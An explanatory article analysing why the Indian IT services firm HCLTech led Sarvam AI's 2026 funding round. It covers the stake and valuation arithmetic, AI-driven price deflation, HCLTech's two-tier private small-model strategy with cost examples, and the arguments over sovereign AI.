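# Why HCLTech led Sarvam AI's $300 million funding round

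## The two companies and the terms of the deal

HCLTech is an Indian IT services company, and Sarvam AI is an Indian start-up that develops AI models. On 15 June 2026, HCLTech announced that it would pay ₹1,427.25 crore (₹14.27 billion, or about $150 million) for a 10.46% stake in Sarvam. This made it the lead investor in a funding round that Sarvam aimed to bring to $300 million. The terms come from HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026), a filing to the stock exchanges under the rules of SEBI, India's securities regulator. Sarvam issued a press release the same day, which HCLTech republished as *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026).

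### HCLTech

HCLTech (legally HCL Technologies Limited) is an IT services company based in Noida, near Delhi, and listed on India's two main stock exchanges. In mid-2026 it had yearly revenue of about $14.8 billion, 223,889 employees and $2.84 billion of net cash (cash and similar holdings minus debt). It builds, runs and maintains other organisations' computer systems, mostly with its own staff. A bank might pay it to operate data centres and networks, an insurer to move old software onto rented cloud computers, and a manufacturer to design and test a product's electronics. HCLTech also licenses software it owns, but most of its income comes from people's work.

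Clients buy that work under a few kinds of contract. In a "time and materials" contract, the client pays a rate for each hour or day an engineer works. In a fixed-price contract, the firm quotes a sum for a defined project and bears the loss if the project overruns. In a managed services contract, which lasts several years, the firm takes over a whole function, such as a help desk, for a regular fee that the client usually expects to fall as the firm becomes more efficient. Salaries are the main cost in every case, so profit depends mainly on the gap between what the client pays and what the firm pays its staff. The firm can widen that gap by doing more of the work in India, where salaries are lower, leaving fewer engineers idle between projects, or putting many junior staff under a few senior ones.

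Growth in this business has usually meant hiring. HCLTech brings in about $66,000 in revenue per employee a year. For July to September 2026, the second quarter of FY27 (April 2026 to March 2027), it reported an operating margin of 18.2% and a record $3.3 billion in new contracts.

AI threatens the link between revenue and headcount. If a coding model lets four engineers do the work of five, a client that pays by the hour pays for four, and a client with a managed services contract asks for the saving to be passed on at renewal. The industry calls this fall in what clients pay for existing work "AI deflation". HCLTech reports its newer AI work separately as "advanced AI revenue", a category it defines itself and that is not comparable with other firms' AI figures.

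The Sarvam investment is small for HCLTech, at about 1% of a year's revenue and about 5% of net cash, and the company could pay for it without borrowing.

### Sarvam AI

Sarvam, whose legal name is Axonwise Private Limited, is based in Bengaluru. According to HCLTech, it was incorporated on 14 July 2023, though some press accounts say it was founded in August. Its founders are Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan. Business Today (2026) reported that both came from AI4Bharat, a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that builds AI for Indian languages. Both had also worked on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which the state and private firms provide services such as identity checks and payments.

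Before 2026 the company had raised comparatively little. Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding* records a Series A round of $41 million in December 2023, which the venture capital firm Lightspeed led. (Start-ups letter their main funding rounds in order, so the 2026 round is the Series B. A "unicorn" is a private company worth at least $1 billion.)

Sarvam's main products use foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many tasks. Earlier in 2026 it presented two language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. The numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Sarvam trained both from scratch in India rather than starting from another company's model. It also makes speech models and Sarvam Vision, which reads records and handwriting in Indian languages.

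The smaller language model can run on consumer hardware. That makes it close to a small language model (SLM), the industry's term for a model that an organisation can run cheaply on its own machines, often after tuning it to a single industry or client. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models matter to the economics of the deal because a client or an IT services company can build on one without first buying a stake in its developer.

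A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. Sarvam uses the term for the model it is training next, which it intends for coding, cybersecurity and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) reported in October that the company planned to launch a trillion-parameter model within six months.

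Around the models Sarvam sells a platform for voice and text conversations, another for agents, and an inference service for software developers. In June it gave these figures for their use:

- more than 2 million conversations a day;
- 10 million requests a day from developers' programs;
- over half a million hours of transcribed audio a month;
- a project to digitise more than 35 million pages, from insurance forms to land records.

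These figures are the company's own counts of activity, and they give little idea of its income, which was still very small. The customers HCLTech listed in its filing are all Indian: the insurers SBI Life and LIC, the financial companies IDFC and Tata Capital, and the payments and credit company CRED. Sarvam concentrates on banking, insurance, government technology and defence. It also has state backing, as the government's IndiaAI Mission chose it as one of 12 organisations to develop foundation models, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office.

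HCLTech describes Sarvam's business as including models, ordinary subscription software and "services as software", the industry's phrase for software that does a job a client would otherwise pay a service provider's staff to do. At least one of Sarvam's ambitions therefore overlaps with the work HCLTech is paid to do.

Both companies describe Sarvam's business as sovereign AI, which usually means AI whose models, data and computers stay under a country's control. Sarvam also uses the term for control by a single company, as does HCLTech when it includes private enterprises among the buyers. "Full-stack", which also recurs in the announcements, describes an offer covering every layer: data centre, computing, models, applications and the services around them.

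In June HCLTech listed India as the only country where Sarvam had a presence. Sarvam has since begun to look abroad. Das reported a plan for an office in San Francisco, and Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) reports that in November the company appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former managing director of Google Cloud India, as president and chief business officer. When the two companies signed, though, Sarvam lacked the foreign customers that HCLTech had in large numbers.

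### What HCLTech bought

HCLTech agreed to buy 41,421 shares for cash, which works out at about ₹344,570 a share. It expected to complete the purchase within two weeks of signing and classed it as a minority investment. No regulator had to approve the deal, and HCLTech stated that its promoters (the Indian term for a company's founding or controlling shareholders) had no interest in Sarvam. Sarvam was to spend the money on research, training its next models and computing capacity.

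The announcement describes HCLTech as the "lead strategic investor". A strategic investor wants business advantages from the company it funds as well as a financial return, and normally secures those advantages through contract terms. HCLTech disclosed no such terms. The filing does not mention a seat on Sarvam's board, exclusive use of Sarvam's models in any market or industry, or a right to buy more shares later. HCLTech also did not disclose what it will pay to use the models, or which company will own a model the two build together for a client.

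These gaps affect what the stake is worth. Without exclusivity, a rival IT services company could offer Sarvam's models to the same clients. An option to buy more shares at a fixed price would let HCLTech increase its stake cheaply if the models succeeded, and a board seat would give it early knowledge of what Sarvam intends to train. HCLTech may hold some of these rights. Its filing used a standard ten-item form that doesn't cover commercial agreements of this kind, so their absence is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

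HCLTech's shares alone give it limited power. Under India's Companies Act, major steps such as changing a company's articles of association require a special resolution, which passes with three quarters of the votes cast. With about a tenth of the shares, HCLTech ordinarily cannot block one without other shareholders' support. The founders can, because they held 38.44% between them after the round closed, according to Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA*. Some coverage has wrongly called the founders' stake a majority.

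### Who put up the $300 million

Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) gives the amount actually raised as $234 million, although accounts of the deal commonly say that HCLTech led a $300 million investment in June. Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI $300 million Series B fundraise* (2026), for instance, reported that month that the company had raised the full $300 million. Sarvam encouraged the confusion by using "$300 Million" as a headline in its announcement.

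That $234 million was a first close, meaning that some investors had signed while Sarvam was still looking for the rest. HCLTech supplied $150 million, or 64% of it. The remaining $84 million came from the venture capital firms Bessemer Venture Partners, a new investor, and Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners, which already held shares. Sarvam did not publish how much each of the three invested. Business Today reported that Lightspeed, which led the 2023 round, did not take part. A later article in Entrepreneur India includes Lightspeed among the June investors, but Sarvam's list does not.

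The investors differed from those in earlier press reports. In May, Sarvam was reported to be in advanced talks to raise between $200 million and $250 million. *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech at $1.5Bn Valuation* (Outlook Business, 2026) named the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Accel as the lead investors, with HCLTech as a further participant. In June, HCLTech was the lead investor, and Sarvam named neither Nvidia nor Accel. Sarvam gave no date for raising the remaining $66 million.

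Sarvam raised the rest of the money within two months. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) reported on 6 August that a second group of investors had completed the round. Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B Extension* (2026) gave the details from Sarvam's filing with India's Registrar of Companies. Nvidia paid about ₹238 crore ($25 million) for 1.66% of the company, and the investment firm Glade Brook Capital paid about ₹190 crore for 1.33%. Most of the rest came from Gaja Capital, IndiGo Ventures, individuals and family offices. Entrepreneur India also lists the investment firm Activate, and neither article mentions Accel.

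Nvidia is also a strategic investor. Sarvam trains and runs its models on Nvidia's chips and needs more of them as it grows. HCLTech's interest is instead in selling the finished models to clients.

The June and August sums add up to about $308 million for the year. The data company Tracxn, whose figures Das reports, puts the total at $345 million, from two rounds of $255 million and $90 million. The lower total is more credible because it matches the number and price of the shares Sarvam issued.

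### How $150 million came to 10.46%

Sarvam announced the June funding with a post-money valuation of $1.5 billion, which is the value investors put on the company including the new money. A $150 million investment at that valuation should buy exactly 10% of the company, but HCLTech reported a stake of 10.46%.

The likely explanation is that the $1.5 billion described Sarvam after the whole $300 million round. Subtracting $300 million leaves a value of $1.2 billion before any new money came in. By the first close only $234 million had been committed, so the company's value at that point was $1.2 billion plus $234 million, or $1.434 billion, and $150 million divided by $1.434 billion is 10.46%. As later investors paid in, the same shares would become a smaller fraction of a larger company:

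| Stage | Raised in the round | Value including new money | HCLTech's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First close, June 2026 | $234 million | $1.434 billion | 10.46% |
| Full round as planned | $300 million | $1.5 billion | 10.00% |
| After the August extension | about $308 million | about $1.51 billion | 9.95% |

This calculation is inferred from the companies' figures, and neither company has published it, but the August share issue provides an independent check. If 41,421 shares made up 10.46% of Sarvam in June, the company then had about 396,000 shares. In August, Sarvam issued another 20,251 at ₹344,570 each, bringing the total to about 416,000. HCLTech still held 41,421 shares, or 9.95% of the new total, which matches the diluted stake Kanchwala reported.

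Nvidia and the others bought in at the same valuation in August as HCLTech had in June, about seven weeks earlier, so the second close gave HCLTech no paper gain. It did show that other investors, including some with no services business to promote, would pay as much.

The kind of share may have differed, however. HCLTech described its purchase as equity shares, which strictly means ordinary shares, whereas all but seven of the 20,251 shares in the August issue were preference shares. Holders of preference shares usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. If HCLTech meant ordinary shares, it paid the same price for a weaker claim on Sarvam's assets. But companies sometimes use "equity" loosely in such filings, and Sarvam has not published the rights attached to either class, so the difference may only be one of wording.

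### The three benefits HCLTech named

HCLTech had to state the purpose of the investment in the filing. It first said that Sarvam would gain access to HCLTech's clients and funds for research and computing, then listed three things the investment would enable HCLTech to do.

1. **Build models for particular industries and clients.** HCLTech would develop language models and AI products for its clients around the world, with what it called "compelling price-to-performance outcomes". For this to work, a model from the partnership must do a client's job well enough, and cheaply enough, to win against models that the client can already rent or download.
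2. **Use Sarvam's command of many languages, in India and elsewhere.** HCLTech wants to extend these capabilities to governments' sovereign AI projects and to ordinary corporate work in other markets. Sarvam built its strengths around Indian languages and Indian records, so their value to a client in Europe or North America is far from obvious.
3. **Speed up the adoption of sovereign AI.** The buyers HCLTech has in mind are governments, regulated industries and companies that want "localized, secure, and compliant AI deployments". This benefit depends on how many such buyers exist and on whether they would choose an Indian supplier.

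The chief executive, C Vijayakumar, went further in the press release, speaking of creating a "full-stack AI platform for enterprises and governments". A full stack usually includes data centres, but the filing contains no plan for any. HCLTech gave no revenue target, date or client name for the three benefits, and no estimate of the return it expects on the shares.

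## HCLTech's own case: small private models as a new line of work

HCLTech's argument for the deal starts with the falling price of its existing work. On 13 July 2026, four weeks after the Sarvam announcement, chief executive C Vijayakumar told analysts that companies increasingly want small language models that run inside their own networks and learn from their own data (*HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). Building and running these models would give HCLTech something new to sell as its older work shrinks.

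### AI deflation

Vijayakumar had described the problem three months earlier in HCLTech's *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). As a rough example, he said a contract once worth $100 million might now sell for $80 million. A firm facing that price cut must win a quarter more work to book the same total. HCLTech's new contracts for the year to March 2026 came to $9.3 billion, no more than the year before. Vijayakumar said the company had also turned down deals worth at least $1 billion because they no longer made sense at the prices on offer.

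Clients already expected price cuts before AI. One analyst on the April call put the usual cut at 10% to 15% over the life of a renewed contract, and asked whether AI deflation was just a new name for it. Vijayakumar replied that his estimates covered only the additional effect of AI. The older kind of cut takes effect every spring in HCLTech's large managed services contracts, and in April to June 2026 it helped push revenue down 0.5% from the previous quarter.

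Competition makes it hard for IT services companies to keep the savings from AI for themselves. In a newsletter from the Indian broker Zerodha, Kashish quotes the finance chief of the rival firm Infosys as expecting most productivity gains to go back to clients. HCLTech has chosen to offer clients the savings before they ask. Vijayakumar said in 2025 that clients who let HCLTech use AI Force, its platform for automating its own services, would pay it somewhat less, and that the company accepted this. The Reuters reporter Dugar wrote in *HCL Technologies* that by September 2026 clients were demanding steep price cuts from all the large Indian firms, and the firms were increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours.

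### Three categories of work

In April Vijayakumar divided the whole IT services industry into three categories according to how AI affects demand.

| Category | Examples | Share of industry | Expected yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-disrupted | Application support, traditional infrastructure operations, customer support | 40% | Down 3% to 5% for a few years |
| AI-amplified | Data, cybersecurity, cloud | 55% | Up about 10% or more |
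| AI-native | Building AI data centres, AI engineering, chip design | 5% | Up about 30% |

He expected AI-disrupted work to shrink eventually to a quarter of what clients spend, and AI-native work to pass a fifth within five years. At the growth rates in the table, disrupted work would make up about 23% of the market after five years, which fits his forecast, but AI-native work would make up only about 13%. To reach a fifth in that time, AI-native work would have to grow by more than 40% a year.

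Vijayakumar put the deflation for HCLTech's own mix of services at 2% to 3% a year. He used the figure to explain the company's growth forecast, so he seems to have meant a reduction in total revenue. On revenue of $14.66 billion, that is between $290 million and $440 million a year. The 2% to 3% figure also suggests that disrupted work makes up well over half of HCLTech's business, compared with 40% for the industry, unless HCLTech's prices for that work are falling unusually fast.

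Vijayakumar said very little of this loss had reached the accounts by April, and he expected it to appear from FY27 onwards. He accepted that better models could raise the estimate for software development. He thought the estimate would hold elsewhere because AI still needed a person to approve its work, such as fixes to live systems. This judgement is the least secure part of the forecast because it was based on the models of April 2026.

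HCLTech wants its AI-native work to grow by 25% to 30% a year. In April it named five areas for this growth: physical AI (robots, cameras and other machines), building AI data centres, designing chips that run AI models, marketing services, and its own software platforms. Small models for clients were not listed as a separate area, but by July they had become a prominent part of the strategy, and Vijayakumar presented Sarvam as a partner in building them.

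### The two-tier design

Vijayakumar gave two reasons why clients would want small models. The first is control. He argued that a company's data and know-how are among its most valuable assets, and that it does not want their value to pass into another firm's model. The second is the cost of tokens, which clients had hardly discussed three to six months earlier but became concerned about once they moved from trials to wide use. He thought the price per token might fall and total bills still rise, because companies would use many more tokens.

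HCLTech's answer is a design with two tiers:

1. The client starts from a rule HCLTech calls "zero trust". By default, no data, prompt or background information leaves the client's network.
2. A small model, tuned on the client's data, handles work inside that boundary. It runs on the client's own machines or in a virtual private cloud, which is a section of a cloud provider's system closed to other customers. This is Tier 1.
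3. A request that needs a more capable model passes through a gateway, which is software that also sits inside the client's network. The gateway removes sensitive data, logs the request and controls what it costs.
4. A frontier model outside the network receives the edited request and sends back an answer. This is Tier 2, and Vijayakumar said clients should use it "very selectively".

At an insurer, for example, the small model might summarise a customer's medical report without the report leaving the building. If an engineer needed help with a difficult piece of software, the gateway could remove names and policy numbers from the request and pass it to a frontier model.

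The zero-trust rule and Tier 2 partly conflict, since even an edited request leaves the network. Software can remove names and account numbers fairly reliably, but know-how is harder to remove because it is often the substance of the request. If the insurer wants help improving its formula for pricing policies, it has to send the formula. The gateway must then either block the request or let out what the client wanted to protect. This happens less often if the small model is good enough to do demanding work itself, so the promised privacy depends on the model's quality as well as on where it runs.

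There are other ways to keep data private. A Morgan Stanley analyst pointed out in July that IT services companies had not needed their own infrastructure when clients moved to the cloud, because they worked with the large cloud providers. Vijayakumar agreed that a client could still set up a private connection to such a provider. He argued that small models were better for sensitive data and very attractively priced for their performance, but he gave no figures.

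### Where HCLTech would earn money

When a company rents a frontier model, most of the revenue goes to the model's developer. A private model requires much more work from an IT services company, and HCLTech could charge for that work at several stages.

| Step | The work | How HCLTech could charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Finding, cleaning and combining the client's records | Project fees and software licences |
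| Training | Choosing a base model, tuning it and testing it | Project fees |
| Hosting | Providing the computers that run the model | A regular charge, or part of a larger contract |
| Operation | Updating the model, running the gateway, watching for errors | A managed services fee |

Data preparation is the step closest to what HCLTech sells today. Its software division has products for most of the process. DataConnect combines records and checks their quality, while Ingres, Informix, Zen and VectorAI DB store them. Another product controls who may use the data and how. In July 2026 HCLTech completed its purchase of Jaspersoft, which turns data into charts and reports. Extra demand would help the division, whose revenue in April to June was 5.3% lower than a year before.

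Some of that demand already exists. Vijayakumar reported strong growth in data and analytics work for banks and other financial clients, much of it to prepare for AI. HCLTech can earn this money whichever model the client chooses later, so the growth is weak evidence for the Sarvam deal.

Training would be newer work for HCLTech. Vijayakumar said that every client's model would need a great deal of data work and possibly intensive research, and he compared the opportunity to a new wave of engineering services. HCLTech plans its own data centre business for hosting. It intends to use some of the capacity itself and include the cost in the price of managed services contracts for clients abroad.

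The company also hopes to depend less on selling its employees' time. In a 2025 remark quoted by Kashish, Vijayakumar said the industry had to combine people with platforms and intellectual property, and that a services firm gained very little leverage from a platform someone else owned. HCLTech can sell a program it owns to many clients at little extra cost.

Private models only partly fit that ambition. A model tuned on one bank's data cannot serve a rival bank without defeating the purpose of keeping it private. HCLTech could reuse its methods and software, and perhaps a base banking model that contains no client's secrets, but it would have to repeat the final tuning for each bank. Repeating that work is good for revenue, but it also means much of the new business would still grow by adding engineers, as the old business did.

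### An example from IT operations

A small model for IT operations would draw on work that HCLTech knows well. In July it won a $1.14 billion contract to manage workplace technology and networks for a large European company, according to Business Standard's *HCLTech's next test* (2026). Such work leaves a long record of faults, error logs and engineers' repairs. A model tuned on that record could sort each new fault, suggest a cause and draft a repair for an engineer to approve.

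Suppose a client has 100,000 faults and requests a month, which the industry calls tickets. If the model reads and writes 30,000 tokens for each one, most of them from logs and past cases, it will use 3 billion tokens a month. HCLTech has given no costs for its design, so the prices in this example are round assumptions and not any supplier's actual rates:

- A frontier model costs $10 per million tokens, averaged over the text it reads and the text it writes.
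- A small model costs $30,000 a month in total. Of this, $10,000 pays for computers and $10,000 for the people who maintain it. The other $10,000 is the monthly share of a $360,000 training project, spread over three years.

| Tickets a month | Tokens a month | Frontier model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 billion | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 billion | $30,000 | $30,000 |
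| 200,000 | 6 billion | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The small model breaks even at 3 billion tokens a month, which is its fixed monthly cost divided by the price of a frontier token. If it could handle only four fifths of the tickets and the frontier model took the rest, the break-even volume would rise to 3.75 billion. If frontier prices halved instead, it would rise to 6 billion.

If a client's use kept growing, it would eventually need more computers, so its fixed cost would rise in steps. Three billion tokens a month is an average of nearly 1,200 a second, day and night, and peaks during office hours would be much higher.

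What the private model is compared with matters even more. A client that does not insist on a private machine can also rent a small open-weight model by the token. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the private model would break even only at 30 billion tokens a month, or a million tickets. Cost alone is therefore a good reason to use small models at large volumes but a weaker reason to own the machine they run on, so clients have to want the privacy as well.

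Lower accuracy could cancel out all of these savings. At 200,000 tickets a month, the private model saves $30,000 compared with the frontier model, or 15 cents a ticket. If each unsolved ticket takes $15 of an engineer's time, that saving disappears when the private model solves just one fewer ticket in every hundred than the frontier model. Vijayakumar said that specialised models are more accurate "where it matters", and his case relies on this, but he offered no test results on the call. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the task.

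If the small model works, the type of contract determines who gains. When the client pays for its own tokens, a cheaper model lowers the client's bill, and HCLTech earns fees for building and maintaining it. Under a fixed-fee managed services contract, HCLTech pays for the tokens and can keep the saving until the client asks for a lower price at renewal. Either way, the model would reduce engineering hours in work that HCLTech already classes as AI-disrupted. The company would be speeding up its own revenue deflation, reasoning that a competitor would otherwise make the same cuts and take the contract.

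### What each company brings

Sarvam's main contribution is its experience of training models from scratch. It also treats local deployment as part of the product (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). When an analyst asked whether HCLTech could take Sarvam's low-cost models to clients abroad, Vijayakumar saw an opportunity there. He said Sarvam would help HCLTech build training infrastructure, tune small models on companies' data and carry out research.

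How much HCLTech needs this help depends on the job. Tuning an existing open-weight model on a few thousand examples is now routine for a competent engineering team. It takes rarer skills to train a model on a large body of new material without damaging its existing knowledge, or to shrink a large model while keeping most of its ability. A developer like Sarvam could help most with those harder jobs. Vijayakumar said HCLTech could also use other developers' models, though he expected the closer partnership with Sarvam to help it do the work better.

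HCLTech brings the clients, as well as the engineers and data software to connect a model to their systems. By July it was using AI Force in 92 client accounts, up from 75 in April. It was also training some staff for a new role it calls "SLM builder". For Tier 2, it already has partnerships with developers of frontier models, including OpenAI and Google.

A small start-up would struggle to build a client network like HCLTech's quickly. Large companies often spend months checking a new supplier's security and finances before giving it access to sensitive data, and HCLTech has already passed those checks at the companies it serves. This is the most convincing part of the case from Sarvam's side, but it explains why Sarvam would want HCLTech as an investor better than why HCLTech needed to buy shares.

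### Advanced AI revenue

HCLTech's sales of newer AI services have grown quickly. In October 2025, the company announced that its advanced AI revenue had passed $100 million for the quarter (HCLTech, 2025), and later growth rates imply a figure of about $123 million. HCLTech's *Investor Release* (2026) reports the next quarter's growth, and the April and July calls gave the figures for the first half of 2026. IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026) gives the latest figure.

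| Quarter | Advanced AI revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about $123 million | – |
| October to December 2025 | about $146 million | 19.9% |
| January to March 2026 | $155.1 million | 6.1% |
| April to June 2026 | $171 million | 10.6% |
| July to September 2026 | $219 million | 28.4% |

HCLTech (2026) also reported an "annualized" figure of $876 million in October, which is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The category brought in about $691 million over the four quarters to September.

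Sarvam is unlikely to have caused the fastest growth, even though it came in the first full quarter after the deal. HCLTech signed the deal in mid-June, and preparing a client's data, training a model and putting it to use would normally take months. In July Vijayakumar still described small models as an "early-stage market opportunity" and gave no figure for revenue from Sarvam. Business Standard's account of the October results does not mention Sarvam either.

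Data centre work for other companies is a more likely explanation. In April HCLTech announced a contract worth over $100 million to help a large technology company build and operate AI data centres. In July it reported that a client had added more than $180 million to a similar programme. HCLTech did not say how long the added work would last, but $180 million over one year would be $45 million a quarter. Advanced AI revenue rose by $48 million between the two latest quarters, so one or two such contracts could account for most of the increase.

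It is also unclear how much the category adds to HCLTech's growth. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raised the question of whether AI was creating new demand for these companies or replacing their traditional services. *HCLTech Q2 FY2027 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) reported total revenue of $3.724 billion for July to September. That was up 2.2% from a year earlier in dollars, or 2.6% at constant exchange rates, according to *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

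HCLTech's total revenue rose by about $80 million over the year, while its advanced AI revenue rose by about $96 million. Revenue from everything else therefore fell by about $16 million, even though the company had bought businesses that added to its sales. HCLTech would not have grown without the AI category, which supports Vijayakumar's view that it needs new kinds of work. These totals don't show whether the same clients swapped old services for new ones.

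HCLTech says the new work is also more profitable, with margins on AI services 7% to 10% higher than the company average, Business Standard reported. This could mean percentage points or a proportion of the average, but percentage points fit the other figures better. HCLTech credited advanced AI with 0.32 percentage points of the quarter's improvement in operating margin, or about $12 million. That is about 25% of the $48 million in added AI revenue, which is consistent with AI services earning 7 points more than the company's average margin of 18%.

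At that margin, the Sarvam investment could be worthwhile even if it brought in little revenue relative to HCLTech's size. An extra $60 million of revenue a year, or twenty clients paying $3 million each annually, would produce $15 million of operating profit. That is a 10% return on the $150 million investment, before tax and any change in the value of the shares. But HCLTech normally earns much more on its capital, and it would need over $240 million a year from the partnership to match the 40.7% return it reported in July. Both calculations include only revenue that HCLTech could not have won with another developer's model.

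## The case from demand for sovereign AI

Governments, banks, insurers and defence bodies have more reason than most clients to care who developed their AI model and where it runs. They hold sensitive records and answer to regulators or ministers, and some cannot let a service stop. Supporters of the deal argue that these buyers will pay for AI they control, and that Sarvam gives HCLTech something to sell them. Agarwal (2026), in *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam*, reported that governments, banks, healthcare organisations and defence bodies increasingly want AI infrastructure that keeps sensitive data within national borders. Dina (2026), in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round*, thought an Indian-controlled model would appeal to HCLTech clients nervous about sending data through American clouds. Both articles describe interest in such AI, but evidence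 of spending is much harder to find.

### The fear of a "digital colony"

Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had made the political argument for months before the deal. At a government AI summit in February 2026, he warned that India would become a "digital colony" if it relied on other countries for such a basic technology, Asianet Newsable reported. He developed the comparison in a speech in Bengaluru in November, saying that India once exported cotton and imported cloth, and now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). He said an Indian user's question leaves the country, helps train a foreign model and makes that model more attractive to the next user.

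Raghavan's point about giving away training material applies more to consumers than to the clients HCLTech wants. Large AI developers generally promise business customers not to train on their data without permission. A bank with such a contract may still distrust the promise or worry about where its data goes, but it is not giving that data away for training.

The Financial Times covered the same theme that month under the headline "India pins hopes on AI start-up to avoid becoming 'digital colony'", according to Techkoll's *Sarvam har fått statligt stöd och hämtat 234 miljoner dollar* (2026). A Chinese summary of the article, 观察者网's *印度AI公司：我们优势很大，有能力赶上中美* (2026), sets out the economic argument. Until recently, Indian technology companies thought they could leave frontier models to others and concentrate on applications. They now worry about long-term dependence on foreign suppliers, whose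 services cost Indian buyers more whenever the rupee falls. Sarvam is responding by combining low costs with a large home market and Indian languages, and its founders hope other developing countries will copy the approach.

Pratyush Kumar, the other co-founder, has put more weight on price and ownership. In the June press release that HCLTech filed, he said Sarvam wanted to supply AI at a cost every company and government could afford, and was working on a way for companies to "own and operate their own sovereign AI". A ministry that fears foreign control and a manufacturer that wants to own its model could both be customers, but they would be buying different things.

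### Three meanings of sovereignty

A buyer who asks for sovereign AI may have any of these requirements in mind:

- **Data location.** The data, and the computers that process it, stay in the country. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, has required payment companies since 2018 to store their payment data in India. Vijayakumar told analysts in July that rules of this kind increasingly oblige suppliers to do work for governments and companies inside the country.
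- **Secure supply.** No foreign government can take the model away. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, argued that India need not win the race to build the best model, but must be a country that "cannot be switched off".
- **Private know-how.** The model's developer learns nothing about how the client does its work. Vijayakumar had this in mind when he told analysts that "sovereign is not just governments; it is for enterprises as well".

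Sarvam's own definition covers countries and companies alike, which blurs the differences. They matter for HCLTech because a client can often meet one requirement without Sarvam, as this comparison shows:

| Requirement | US model rented from an Indian data centre | Sarvam model rented from Sarvam | Sarvam model on the client's own machines | Another open-weight model on the client's own machines |
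|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data location | Usually met | Met | Met | Met |
| Secure supply | Not met | Met for current models | Met for the copy the client holds | Met for the copy the client holds |
| Private know-how | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Met | Met |

Foreign suppliers can meet the data location requirement more easily than any other, by renting space in an Indian data centre. Some buyers will still object that American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Sarvam has an advantage with those buyers, as would any other Indian company that ran a model on Indian computers.

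Whether a company's know-how stays private depends on who operates the servers running the model. A bank that sends its requests to Sarvam's servers keeps its data in India but still reveals its working methods to a model developer, and it makes no difference that the developer is Indian. To keep those methods from every developer, the bank needs a model inside its own network, as in HCLTech's two-tier design.

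An Indian developer should matter most for security of supply. Sarvam trained its models in India, and the US government cannot order an Indian company to withdraw its models as it can an American one. Dina reports that Sarvam released both its language models as open source, so a client with a copy could also keep using them if Sarvam failed. But rival IT services companies can download them too. An open-weight model from China or the United States also offers nearly the same protection once a client has a copy, although the client cannot count on receiving the next version.

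Sarvam's servers still depend on American semiconductors, according to a Financial Times article cited by 观察者网. The US government would find it hard to disable chips already installed in an Indian data centre, so a client's present model would probably keep running through a trade dispute. The supply of new models is less secure, because training one with more than 100 billion parameters takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), according to NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector*. If chip exports stopped, Sarvam could keep serving its clients for some years with ageing chips and models while competitors abroad moved ahead.

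BasisPoint Insight's *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round* adds that Sarvam's investors include American venture capital firms. This seems a smaller problem than the chips, since an ordinary minority investor has no obvious way to withdraw a model from use.

Sarvam no longer sells only Indian models. In November it opened Token Factory, which gives developers access to its own and other companies' models on GPUs in India. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, notes that these include several Chinese open-weight models. It considers it fair to ask whether a company with preferential access to state-supported GPUs should build a business around foreign models, but places more of the blame on the lack of a wider industrial policy. A buyer who cares only about keeping data in India may be happy with a Chinese model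 in an Indian data centre. Token Factory suggests that Sarvam expects many such buyers, who are customers for its computers more than for its research.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days before HCLTech announced its investment, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. This showed that the US government could take a model away from its users. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) records that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

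For supporters of sovereign AI, the restriction made a hypothetical danger real. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) appeared on 15 June, about three hours before HCLTech's announcement. It presented the restriction as support for Raghavan's warnings of "technological colonisation". It contrasted those warnings with the position of Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys chairman and an architect of India's digital identity system, who had wanted India to lead the world in uses of AI. A country that builds its applications on foreign models is exposed if it loses access to them.

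The episode did not cause the investment. In May, Outlook Business had already named HCLTech as a likely investor. The withdrawal came on a Friday and the announcement the following Monday, too little time to negotiate and approve a $150 million purchase. But the withdrawal gave HCLTech's sales staff a recent example to use with any client who thought the risk far-fetched.

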